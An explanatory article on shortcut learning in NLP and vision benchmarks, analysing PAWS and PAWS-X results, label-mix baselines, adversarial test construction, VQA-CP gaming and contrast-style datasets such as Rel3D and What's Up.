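B and C can now form a new pair, which needs no further rating. C means the same as A and B does not, so B and C are not paraphrases. If both had meant the same as A, they would have been paraphrases of each other. If neither had, the label would be unknown, because two sentences can both differ in meaning from A and still mean the same as each other, so the procedure leaves out such pairs. It also pairs B with back translations of A, and back translations of B with A and its back translations, wherever the labels allow it. As a result, some non-paraphrases also have the light rewording typical of back translation, which would otherwise be a strong clue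 that a pair is a paraphrase.

### 677 pairs to test on

| Part | Training pairs | Development pairs | Test pairs | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | 11,988 | 677 | none | 31.3% |
| PAWS-Wiki | 49,401 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 44.2% |
| PAWS-Wiki-Swap | 30,397 | none | none | 9.6% |

PAWS has 108,463 labelled pairs. The PAWS-Wiki-Swap subset contains swapped Wikipedia pairs with no matching back translation, which Zhang and colleagues released as extra training data. They also built 656,000 Wikipedia pairs without human labels, assuming that every swapped pair is a non-paraphrase and every back-translated pair is a paraphrase. Judging by the human ratings, this assumption is right for about 88% of swapped pairs and 95% of back-translated pairs.

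The Quora part of PAWS contains only swapped pairs. The researchers didn't use back translation there because the translation systems did badly on Quora questions and the swapped pairs were already less imbalanced between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. As a result, fewer than a third of the Quora pairs are paraphrases.

PAWS-QQP also has no test set, so published scores come from its 677 development pairs. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, does not offer PAWS-QQP because of the licence on Quora's data, so researchers have to rebuild it from the original Quora files with the released scripts.

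### Six models in three settings

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on ordinary QQP pairs and on PAWS-QQP. They then added the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs to the training data, retrained the models and tested them on PAWS-QQP again.

The bag-of-words model, the blind baseline described earlier, turns each sentence into a vector and labels the pair a paraphrase if the vectors' cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. The BiLSTM works the same way but processes each sentence in both directions, so its vector depends on word order. ESIM adds layers that compare the two BiLSTM encodings. DecAtt matches individual words across the two sentences and ignores word order. DIIN arranges all the word-by-word comparisons in a grid and finds patterns in it with the kind of network used on images. BERT processes both sentences together and has over 100 million parameters, compared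 with DIIN's 590,000.

| Model | Trained on QQP, tested on QQP (%) | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP (%) | Trained on QQP and PAWS-QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

All six models lose more than 45 points between the first column and the second. New subject matter can't explain much of this drop, because the PAWS-QQP sentences are rearranged Quora questions. With PAWS pairs in its training data, BERT recovers nearly all of its loss, and its accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs stays at 90.5%. The bag-of-words model gains one point, which is seven more pairs classified correctly.

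Two other papers reproduced BERT's low scores. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned the same size of BERT on QQP five times and reported an average of 36.1% on PAWS-QQP, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reported 34.5%.

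### Why not 50%?

BERT scored 33.5%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because it had learned the word-overlap shortcut, which works on QQP, and applied it to a dataset with a different mix of labels.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap in QQP as the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It averages 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for non-paraphrases. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych trained a simple classifier on overlap features alone, and it correctly labelled almost 80% of QQP's training pairs. Overlap is little help in distinguishing paraphrases from non-paraphrases in PAWS. According to *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022), the two groups have similar word overlap in PAWS, unlike in the other paraphrase datasets it examined.

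A model that relies on overlap calls nearly every PAWS pair a paraphrase. Its accuracy is then roughly the share of pairs that really are paraphrases. Let π be that share, a the model's accuracy on paraphrases and b its accuracy on non-paraphrases. Then

accuracy = π·a + (1 − π)·b

A model that always answers "paraphrase" has a = 1 and b = 0, so its accuracy is π. A model that always answers "not a paraphrase" has an accuracy of 1 − π. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of the pairs in PAWS-QQP as a whole are paraphrases, so these two models would score about 31% and 69%.

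However, the scores come from the 677 development pairs, and their label share is slightly different. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, put it at 28.2%, which is 191 paraphrases and 486 non-paraphrases. Their results for ELECTRA-large, a later language model, provide a check. Fine-tuned on QQP, it was right on 93.7% of the paraphrases, 42.0% of the non-paraphrases and 56.6% of all the pairs. Solving the equation for π gives

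π = (56.6 − 42.0) / (93.7 − 42.0) ≈ 0.282

One possible reason for the lower share is that annotators sometimes "corrected" a swapped sentence back into its source. This created pairs of identical sentences, which are paraphrases by definition. Zhang and colleagues removed these pairs from the development set but kept them in the training data, because a model trained without them could learn to rate identical sentences as different.

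Always answering "paraphrase" therefore scores 28.2% on the 677 pairs used for evaluation, and always answering "not paraphrase" scores 71.8%. BERT scored 33.5%, about five points above always answering "paraphrase", or 36 more correct pairs.

Utama and colleagues report the two accuracies separately for a BERT model trained on QQP. It was right on 96.9% of PAWS paraphrases and 9.8% of non-paraphrases. With π = 0.282, these figures give

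0.282 × 96.9 + 0.718 × 9.8 ≈ 34.4

which is close to the scores in the other experiments. In other words, BERT answers "paraphrase" for 96.9% of the true paraphrases and for 90.2% of the other pairs. It distinguishes them a little. If both kinds of pair counted equally, its accuracy would be 53%, slightly above chance. The overall score falls well below 50% because most of the pairs belong to the kind that BERT almost always gets wrong.

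The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which Zhang and colleagues also report, supports the same conclusion. It measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases across all decision thresholds. Random ranking would give an AUC of about 28%, the share of pairs that are paraphrases. BERT's AUC after training on QQP was 35.1%, so raising its threshold for answering "paraphrase" would not have helped much. The bag-of-words model, ESIM and DecAtt all scored between 26% and 28%.

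The label mix also makes small differences between low scores hard to interpret. A program that ignores the sentences and answers "paraphrase" with probability r has an expected accuracy of

0.282r + 0.718(1 − r) = 0.718 − 0.436r

Lowering r from 1 to 0.75 raises the score from 28% to 39% and requires no understanding of the sentences. This may be why ESIM had the best score of the six models after training on QQP, 38.9%, even though only the bag-of-words model did worse on QQP itself. Tu and colleagues also trained a BERT model from scratch, without pre-training on general text. Its QQP accuracy was about eight points lower than that of ordinary BERT, but its PAWS-QQP accuracy was higher, at 40.6%. This doesn't show that pre-training makes a model worse at word order, because a less accurate model may simply answer "not a paraphrase" more often.

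### What 85.0% should be compared with

Training on PAWS pairs can teach a model that most of them are non-paraphrases. A model that learned only this and answered "not a paraphrase" every time would raise its accuracy from about 28% to 71.8%. The natural comparison for BERT's 85.0% is therefore 71.8%, and the 51.5-point gain in the table greatly overstates how much BERT learned about word order.

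The remaining 13 points are still a large improvement. With 677 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy of 85% is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 677) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. BERT is right on about 90 more pairs than the constant answer and makes a little over half as many errors. Sampling error does matter for the comparison with DIIN, whose score is only eight pairs lower.

The other models did much worse by this standard. The BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt gained between 23 and 34 points from the PAWS training pairs, but all three finished below 71.8%. Their accuracy alone is no evidence that they learned to use word order, and DecAtt, which can't use word order, gained the most. But DecAtt's AUC rose from 26.3% to 51.1%, so it must have learned more than a new default answer. It presumably learned which words tend to appear in each kind of pair.

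The bag-of-words model's 30.0% is surprising for the opposite reason, since it could have scored 71.8% by labeling every pair "not a paraphrase". Its design probably prevented this. Training on QQP, which makes up about 97% of the combined training data, pushes the model to rate pairs with many shared words as similar. The model compares sentences by cosine similarity, which can't easily be high for pairs that share most of their words and low for pairs that share all of them. Its failure to improve therefore shows the limits of this design, and other models that ignore word order can do better.

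### How many pairs does it take?

QQP's training data already contains some pairs like those in PAWS. Tu and colleagues counted 247 non-paraphrases with identical bags of words. That was evidently too few, because errors on same-word pairs lower the accuracy of a rule that ignores word order by only about 0.05% on QQP alone, as calculated earlier. Adding the PAWS-QQP pairs brings the total to roughly 13,000 pairs with the same or nearly the same words, of which about 8,400 are non-paraphrases. A rule that gives all these pairs the same label does best by calling them non-paraphrases, which is wrong for the other 4,600. Those errors amount to 1.1% of the combined data, about twenty times the share in QQP alone.

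Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and DIIN on QQP plus PAWS-QQP samples of different sizes to find out how much the number of added pairs matters. Both models had an AUC of around 30% with no added pairs and 74% with 6,000. Adding the remaining 5,988 pairs raised BERT to 83.1% and DIIN to 77.8%. The gains were slowing, but neither model's AUC had levelled off.

BERT's accuracy after this training is 85.0%. *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (Zhang and Yang, 2019), Google's announcement of the data, gives the accuracy as 83.1, which is actually the AUC.

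Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP and tested BERT on about 10,000 other PAWS pairs. As they added more pairs, accuracy rose on the non-paraphrases and slowly fell on the paraphrases. With all 2,500, overall accuracy was 71.6%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored about 69% if the test pairs had the same label mix as PAWS-QQP as a whole. Much of the early improvement therefore seems to come from BERT answering "paraphrase" less often, and clearly beating that baseline takes more data.

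Tu and colleagues found that several language models learned PAWS-QQP slowly even without QQP's competing examples. When fine-tuned on PAWS-QQP alone, the models struggled to reach 90% accuracy with the full training set. The same models quickly reached 100% with an equal number of examples from HANS, a challenge set for natural language inference that also targets word overlap. HANS sentences are built from a few templates filled with different words. PAWS sentences are more varied and longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and the models' accuracy on PAWS-QQP fell as sentences became longer and more complex.

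### Results on the Wikipedia half

PAWS-Wiki allows more precise comparisons because its test set has 8,000 pairs, which lowers the standard error to about 0.3 points at 90% accuracy. Its labels are also more balanced, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would score 55.8% if the test set has the same label proportions as the full dataset.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the six models on this half. BERT scored 90.4%, DIIN 88.6%, the BiLSTM 71.1%, ESIM 67.2% and DecAtt 57.1%. The bag-of-words model scored 55.8%, the same as always giving the more common answer. These are in-distribution results, like the image models' scores on SpatialSense, because the training and test pairs come from the same generators and raters.

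The most informative result came from replacing DecAtt's word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, so that each word's representation depended on the words around it. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 68.6%. When the researchers first trained both versions on the 656,000 automatically labelled pairs, the original scored 55.8% and the modified version 88.8%. The rest of the model stayed the same, so this is good evidence that sensitivity to context, which a plain bag of words lacks, improves accuracy on PAWS-Wiki.

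Zhang and colleagues also compared the mistakes of the two best models. BERT got 687 test pairs wrong, and DIIN got 280 of those (41%) right. DIIN is right on roughly 90% of pairs overall, so it should have been right on about 90% of these too if its errors were unrelated to BERT's. The two models' errors therefore appear correlated, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are not. This overlap suggests that some pairs are unusually hard or have wrong labels.

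### PAWS-X

Some wrong labels became apparent when Google extended the dataset to other languages. *PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had professionals translate 4,000 PAWS-Wiki pairs into French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The translators worked on each sentence separately, so that its partner wouldn't influence their wording, and skipped the few that were incomplete or ambiguous. The resulting 23,659 pairs keep the labels of the English originals and are split evenly between development and test sets. A machine translation system translated the 49,401 English training pairs into each language.

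Translation avoids the need for the accurate taggers and name recognisers that the word-swapping program would require in every language. But translators can render the same name differently. In one pair, a German translator kept "Slovak" in one sentence and wrote "Slowake" in the other.

The researchers tested a version of BERT pre-trained on 104 languages. Fine-tuned only on the English PAWS pairs, it averaged 78.6% on the six other languages, from 86.0% in Spanish to 70.5% in Japanese. Fine-tuning on English and all the machine-translated pairs raised the average to 87.2%. A bag-of-words model never averaged more than 55.2%, and always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 54.6%. Changing the language tests transfer to a new domain, but not whether BERT avoids the word-overlap shortcut after training on ordinary data, since the English training pairs already break that shortcut.

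With the merged training data, BERT gave the right answer in all seven languages, including English, for 61.7% of the 2,000 test pairs. It was wrong in every language for 32 pairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that most of these were hard or highly ambiguous, and that some had wrong labels or garbled sentences inherited from PAWS. In one pair labeled "paraphrase", Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in one sentence and Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the other.

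## What does a low or high score on such a test prove?

BERT, trained on ordinary Quora questions, scored 33.5% on PAWS-QQP. DRNet scored 71.3% on SpatialSense, no better than a model that wasn't given the photographs. These scores may mean that BERT didn't use word order and DRNet didn't use the image, but a score can also be low because the examples are unusually hard for one particular model or because many of the labels are wrong. A high score can mislead too, because a test can contain shortcuts of its own and developers can tune their methods to it.

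### A test made of BERT's mistakes

If someone built a new test from the 687 PAWS-Wiki pairs that BERT got wrong, BERT would score 0% on it. DIIN, which got 280 of those pairs right, would score 41%, although it was no more accurate than BERT on the full test set. The new test would favor DIIN because it would leave out the pairs that only DIIN got wrong.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial data collection partly because a new model can top the ranking either by making fewer errors than the adversary (the model that the examples were chosen to defeat) or merely by making different ones. They also worry that if the adversary has mastered a skill the task requires, examples of that skill will drop out of the test, and a later model can lack the skill without losing points.

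In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of adversary (the model used to filter the test set) matters. They used 18 language models and four existing datasets. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal representations of the training examples, then removed the test examples that these classifiers reliably got right. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

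On MNLI, a three-label natural language inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. Some of this is probably noise, since small differences can reorder models whose scores all lie between 35% and 45%. But when models served as their own adversary, nearly all fell in the ranking, most by several places, and none rose, whereas noise alone would have moved some up.

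There is less evidence for tests that people write. In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), annotators wrote examples to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, in the second and third. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored about as well as guessing on the last two rounds, while RoBERTa scored well below that. However, only two of their models had served as adversaries for these datasets, and stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones.

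*Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, presents it as a challenge even for models not yet invented. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting such examples in repeated rounds, gives a fuller defence. In it, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks become useless too quickly. Models reached the top of the range on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in about a year, yet they still failed on simple examples. Kiela and colleagues also care more about the worst case than the average case, because people may use these models in critical systems.

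To make the selection fairer, Kiela and colleagues propose using several adversaries with different designs, and testing models on every round as well as on good conventional test sets. The conventional sets would restore much of the coverage that Bowman and Dahl worry about losing. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for models that were not among the adversaries, and assume that a group of good current models is a reasonable stand-in for them. That assumption may fail for a model with a very different design.

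An adversarial test can give good evidence of a weakness but still be a poor way to rank two models with similar scores, especially if one resembles the adversary used to select the examples. PAWS mostly avoids this problem because no classifier's errors determined which pairs it included. In SpatialSense, the adversary was a robot that received only object names and click positions, so the selection mainly disadvantages the blind baselines, which also don't see the image. This makes DRNet's result look worse, since it only tied with one of these disadvantaged baselines.

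### Detecting the swap without judging the meaning

A test that breaks one shortcut can contain others. On SpatialSense, a model given only the bounding boxes scores 68.8%, and adding the object names raises this to 71.1%. The baseline for an image model should therefore be 71.1%, not the 50% expected from guessing. This is only a lower bound on what is possible without the photograph, because a better model might score higher.

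In PAWS-Wiki, the possible cue is which program produced a pair. People judged 88% of the word-swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases and 94.9% of the back-translated pairs to be paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues added recombined pairs, each containing at least one back-translated sentence and usually a swap as well, to weaken this link. They don't report how well the generator still predicts the label, but their published counts allow a rough estimate:

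| Origin of pair | Pairs in PAWS-Wiki | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | 13,250 | about 1,600 |
| Back translation | about 26,900 | about 25,500 |
| Recombination | about 25,250 | about 1,800 |

The estimate assumes that all the back-translated pairs entered the dataset and that 12% of the swapped pairs are paraphrases, as in the original ratings. The numbers for recombined pairs are the totals minus the other two rows.

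A simple rule could answer "not a paraphrase" if two sentences contain exactly the same words, and "paraphrase" otherwise. If back translation always changed at least one word, this rule would be right about 93% of the time on the first two rows alone. It would get most recombined pairs wrong, because they contain a changed word but usually differ in meaning, and its accuracy on the full dataset would fall to about 60%. DecAtt, which compares words without regard to order, scored 57.1%. Recombination therefore seems to work well against shortcuts that ignore word order.

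It is much less effective against a rule that labels a pair "not a paraphrase" whenever two names or other similar words are swapped. If the rule could detect every swap and back translation never produced one, it would be right on about 11,650 swapped pairs, 25,500 back-translated pairs and 23,450 recombined pairs. That is again about 93% of the dataset, more than BERT's 90.4%. A model has to be sensitive to word order to follow this rule, so a high score on PAWS-Wiki is still good evidence of that sensitivity. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge whether a particular swap changes the meaning. Only about 3,400 pairs, or 5% of the dataset, contain a swap that preserves the meaning, and accuracy on those pairs alone would be more informative.

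Zhang and colleagues labelled 656,000 pairs automatically. Training on these before the human-labelled pairs raised ESIM's accuracy from 67.2% to 81.9% and the BiLSTM's from 71.1% to 80.8%, but this doesn't settle whether the models learned the real task. The automatic labels depended only on how each pair was generated, so the models may have learned to recognise swaps. But most of these labels were also correct, so learning the real task from them would have raised accuracy too.

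### Training on the test set

Benchmark designers can look for leftover shortcuts more systematically with an audit that Brown and colleagues recommend. They divide the test set into five parts, fine-tune a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, so every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it. They can use a separate training set instead, but many benchmarks don't have one, and training on the test set can also reveal patterns peculiar to that sample.

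On VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 spatial questions about videos, the text-only model scored 24.7% before this training and 42.7% after it. Questions with numerical answers contributed most to the gain, with the score on them rising from 24.0% to 46.0%. A second version of the audit uses a simpler classifier that shows which cues matter. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of the classifier's predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object in the other questions. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video.

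The scores for individual questions also suggest which ones to rewrite or remove. In a pilot, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand and removed 54% of VSI-Bench. They then tested a video model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions:

| Questions | With video (%) | Without video (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After filtering | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

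Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points on average, so the filters did more than shrink the test. But they also changed its content, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the audit on the filtered set, so it may contain new shortcuts.

An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to an inference dataset, one to the first sentence of each pair (the premise) and one to the second (the hypothesis). The code words A and B together meant "entailment", A and F meant "contradiction", and A and D meant "neutral". Other combinations worked the same way, so neither code word revealed the label by itself.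 A model given both sentences could use the code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence, but a model given only one sentence could not use them.

They found a milder version of this in SNLI, a real inference dataset. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples that the first model got wrong. In one case, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". A person couldn't reasonably infer the answer from that noun, but it led the model to answer "contradiction", probably because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

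### Answering "no" because the training data favour "yes"

Even a test with few leftover shortcuts loses its value if developers design their methods around it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from VQA-CP, a set of questions about images.

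VQA-CP re-splits an existing dataset, VQA v2. It sorts the questions into 65 types by their opening words, groups them by type and answer, and assigns each whole group to either the training set or the test set. If most training questions of some type have the answer "yes", most test questions of that type tend to have the answer "no". A model that learned the usual answer to each type of question would therefore do badly.

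A developer who knows how the split works can reverse the usual answers. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that counts how often each answer goes with each type of question in the training data, then picks answers at random, favouring the rarer ones. It uses neither the image nor the rest of the question. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions with numerical answers, while the best scores among the published methods they compared were 72.8% and 31.1%. It got almost every other question wrong, because a random guess among hundreds of possible answers is rarely right.

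Few developers would submit such a program, but their methods can have a similar effect. One common approach discourages a model from giving a question's usual answer when the image doesn't support it. Teney and colleagues tested a simple version that also trains the model on questions paired with random images and penalises it for giving the original answer. The weight in the table sets how strong that penalty is. The last column comes from 8,000 questions they held out from the VQA-CP training data, and all figures are percentages.

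| Model | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | In-distribution, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Penalty, weight 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| Penalty, weight 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

The larger weight scores highest overall on the test, nearly 17 points above ordinary training. But almost all of this gain comes from yes/no and numerical questions, where reversing the usual answers raises the score. On the other questions, the gain is only 0.2 points. The smaller weight scores lower overall but gains two points on those other questions, which may be a real improvement.

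Two common practices made this problem worse. VQA-CP has no validation set (separate data for choosing a model's settings), so most researchers chose settings by looking at test scores. They also measured in-distribution accuracy after retraining their models on VQA v2, whose answers are much more balanced, leaving less to reverse. After retraining, the model with the larger weight lost only 2.7 points relative to ordinary training, compared with 10.5 in the table.

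Teney and colleagues think researchers should keep using VQA-CP, but they recommend testing a single trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data and focusing on questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical. They also want future benchmarks to include several types and degrees of shift, which would make it harder to exploit how any one shift was constructed.

PAWS-QQP can be gamed in a similar way. Reversing every answer from the BERT model trained on QQP would raise its accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 33.5% to 66.5%, but lower its accuracy on QQP from 90.5% to 9.5%. Testing the same model on both datasets would reveal the problem.

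A subtler trick would pass that check. Suppose a developer kept BERT's answers for most pairs but labelled every pair with identical words "not a paraphrase". This would score about 72% on PAWS-QQP, where most pairs are non-paraphrases. In QQP, the rule would be wrong on about 800 of the 1,000 pairs with identical words, compared with about 200 if they were all labelled paraphrases, but this would lower accuracy on all of QQP by only 0.15 percentage points. Reporting accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would expose the rule, because it gets nearly all the paraphrases in PAWS-QQP wrong.

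PAWS-QQP has no test set, so researchers may choose settings and report results on the same development pairs, which was one of the mistakes made with VQA-CP.

### How selection concentrates wrong labels

When a model's answer differs from the label, the label may be the one that is wrong. This is a particular danger in adversarial collection, which selects for exactly such disagreements. Suppose that a share η of the candidate examples have wrong labels, and that an adversary gives the true answer with probability a. If there are two possible answers and the two kinds of error are independent, the share of wrong labels among the adversary's apparent failures is

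ηa / (ηa + (1 − η)(1 − a))

If 5% of the labels are wrong and the adversary is right 90% of the time, label mistakes account for 0.045/0.14, or 32%, of its apparent failures. If the adversary is right 98% of the time, they account for 72%, because a better adversary leaves fewer real failures to find.

Phang and colleagues observed a trend that fits this calculation. Five people had judged each test example in MNLI and SNLI, and they agreed less on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Some of these examples may be difficult or ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

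The natural remedy is to have other people check each example, as SpatialSense, PAWS and Dynabench all did. SpatialSense also benefits from a weak adversary. If the robot was right about 70% of the time on ordinary relations and 5% of the proposed labels were wrong, only about 11% of its apparent failures would have had wrong labels before the checks.

Some errors and ambiguities remain after these checks, and they limit how high a meaningful score can be. People agree with 94.6% of SpatialSense's labels, and with only 88.8% for "to the left of". A model that scores 96% may be no better at spatial relations than one that scores 94%, only better at predicting the annotators' choices, such as how often they take "left" from the car's point of view.

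Bowman and Dahl make this argument about claims of superhuman performance in general. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some would say yes. A person gives their own view, while a model can learn the more common view from the training labels. The model can then outscore individual people without understanding the sentences any better.

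A test's designers can remove ambiguous examples, as Zhang and colleagues did for PAWS, but a high score then applies only to clear cases. Designers can instead ask models to predict how people's answers will divide, which keeps the ambiguous examples but requires many more human judgements for each one.

### Inferring a shortcut from a low score

A low score is good evidence that a model uses a shortcut only if other likely causes of failure can be excluded. Most of them can be excluded for BERT on PAWS-QQP. BERT labels nearly all the paraphrases and about 90% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases, as a model relying on word overlap would. The sentences are fluent, and people largely agree on the labels. BERT also reaches 85.0% accuracy when its training data include PAWS pairs, so its design doesn't prevent it from using word order.

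DRNet's 71.3% is weaker evidence by itself, because misjudging depth or using the wrong frame of reference could also explain it. The main evidence against DRNet comes from the later image-swapping test, in which few of its answers changed.

A shortcut in the training data doesn't prove that a model relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, where the hypothesis alone often reveals the answer. They selected examples that simple models had got right, mostly ones likely to contain such clues, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise from her walking the ox in a green field to her riding it through the Sahara.

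A model that relied only on clues in the hypothesis would usually keep its old answer after the premise was edited, and be wrong. RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. It clearly used the premise, even though it could often have answered the ordinary examples without it. But it was right only 42% of the time when the answer changed from "neutral" to "entailment", so clues in the hypothesis may still have influenced it. The claim in the paper's title that models don't ignore context is therefore a little too strong.

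### What a high score excludes

If a model scores higher than a known shortcut on the same test, the difference between their accuracies is the minimum share of the test on which the model must have done something other than follow the shortcut. Let m be the model's accuracy and s the shortcut's. Examples that the shortcut gets right can contribute at most s to the model's accuracy, so at least m − s must come from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

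For BERT trained on QQP and PAWS-QQP, m is 85.0%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" gives an s of 71.8%, so the pairs that BERT gets right and this answer gets wrong must make up at least 13.2% of all pairs, or about 89 of the 191 paraphrases. DRNet's lead over the blind baseline on SpatialSense guarantees only about seven relations that DRNet gets right and the baseline gets wrong. The true numbers may be much higher, but we can't tell from the two scores alone.

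The calculation works only for shortcuts whose accuracy somebody has measured or estimated. A model that scored 95% on PAWS-Wiki could not be relying on word overlap alone. But the swap-detecting rule might score about 93% on the same data, which leaves a guaranteed minimum of only 2%. A high score on SpatialSense would show that a model uses more than object names and bounding boxes, but it wouldn't rule out a shortcut in the photographs, such as a type of background that happens to appear more often with one answer.

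The conclusion also depends on the training data. BERT's 85.0% shows that it can learn to distinguish many of these pairs when its training data include thousands of similar ones. Its 33.5% is the relevant score for what it learns from QQP alone, where the word-overlap shortcut still works.

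## What other ways are there to build a test that a shortcut cannot pass?

SpatialSense relies on people to find examples that fool a simple model, and PAWS relies on programs that reword sentences. Other designers have made different choices about who or what produces the examples, whether a model's mistakes determine which examples are kept, and how much changes between examples with different labels. The last choice matters because a model can't use what the examples share to tell their labels apart.

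Three of these tests use images. *Rel3D* (Goyal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) had people arrange objects in virtual rooms. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) photographed household objects in different positions for the What's Up test. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (VSR; Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) had people compare existing photographs. For language, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) generated sentences from templates for the HANS test, and *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) edited existing test examples by hand. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) wrote questions that are easy for people and kept those that some model had got wrong.

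| Test | Who or what makes the examples | Do a model's errors select them? | What changes between matched examples | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialSense | crowd workers | yes | not matched | 17,498 relations |
| PAWS | programs | no | one sentence, in some cases | 108,463 sentence pairs |
| Rel3D | crowd workers | no | position or rotation of one object | 27,336 images |
| What's Up | researchers | no | position of one object | 820 photographs |
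| VSR | crowd workers | no | the whole photograph | 10,972 photo-caption pairs |
| HANS | templates | no | not matched | 30,000 sentence pairs |
| Contrast sets | researchers | no | a small edit | 5,856 edited examples |
| Humanity's First Exam | researchers | yes | wording or visual details | 544 questions |

### Moving one object until the relation fails

For Rel3D, a crowd worker received a relation such as "ball under TV" and a virtual room containing the two objects, then moved, turned and resized them until the relation held. A worker then made the relation false by changing the scene as little as possible, moving or rotating only one object along an axis that the program chose at random. Goyal and colleagues rendered both scenes from the same camera positions and kept the pairs of images whose labels other workers confirmed. Rel3D covers 30 predicates and 67 kinds of object.

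Rel3D pairs each scene where a spatial relation holds with one where it does not, so a language-only model scores exactly 50%, compared with 60.1% on SpatialSense. The two scenes in a pair also have the same background, lighting and textures, whereas SpatialSense does not control for such visual cues in its photographs.

Position is still a cue in Rel3D, because moving an object is the usual way to make a relation false. A model given only the predicate and the bounding boxes scored 74.1%, slightly above all four image models that Goyal and colleagues tested (72.3% to 73.3%). Some of this success is legitimate, because horizontal position is enough to judge "to the left of" if the phrase means the viewer's left. But boxes don't show depth or which way an object faces. A small network given each object's true 3D position, size and orientation scored 85.0%, and people scored 94.3%.

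Rel3D also records the frame of reference, which SpatialSense leaves out. Workers built their scenes without instructions about whose left or right to use. They then saw the scene from another viewpoint and said whether the relation still held. If it did, they had used the object's own frame rather than the viewer's. The dataset treats the two meanings as separate predicates.

The main weakness is that the scenes are artificial. Each contains two objects in an otherwise empty room, and about 20% of the false scenes look unnatural, for instance because a chair hangs in mid-air. A model could use this as a shortcut. If all the true scenes look natural, it would score 60% by answering "false" for every unnatural scene and "true" for the rest, without judging any relation. Workers flagged the unnatural scenes, so researchers can remove them.

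What's Up applies the same idea to real objects. Kamath and colleagues put a camera on a tripod and photographed each pair of objects in four arrangements. In about half of the 205 sets of four photos, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the others, it is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another object on a black tabletop.

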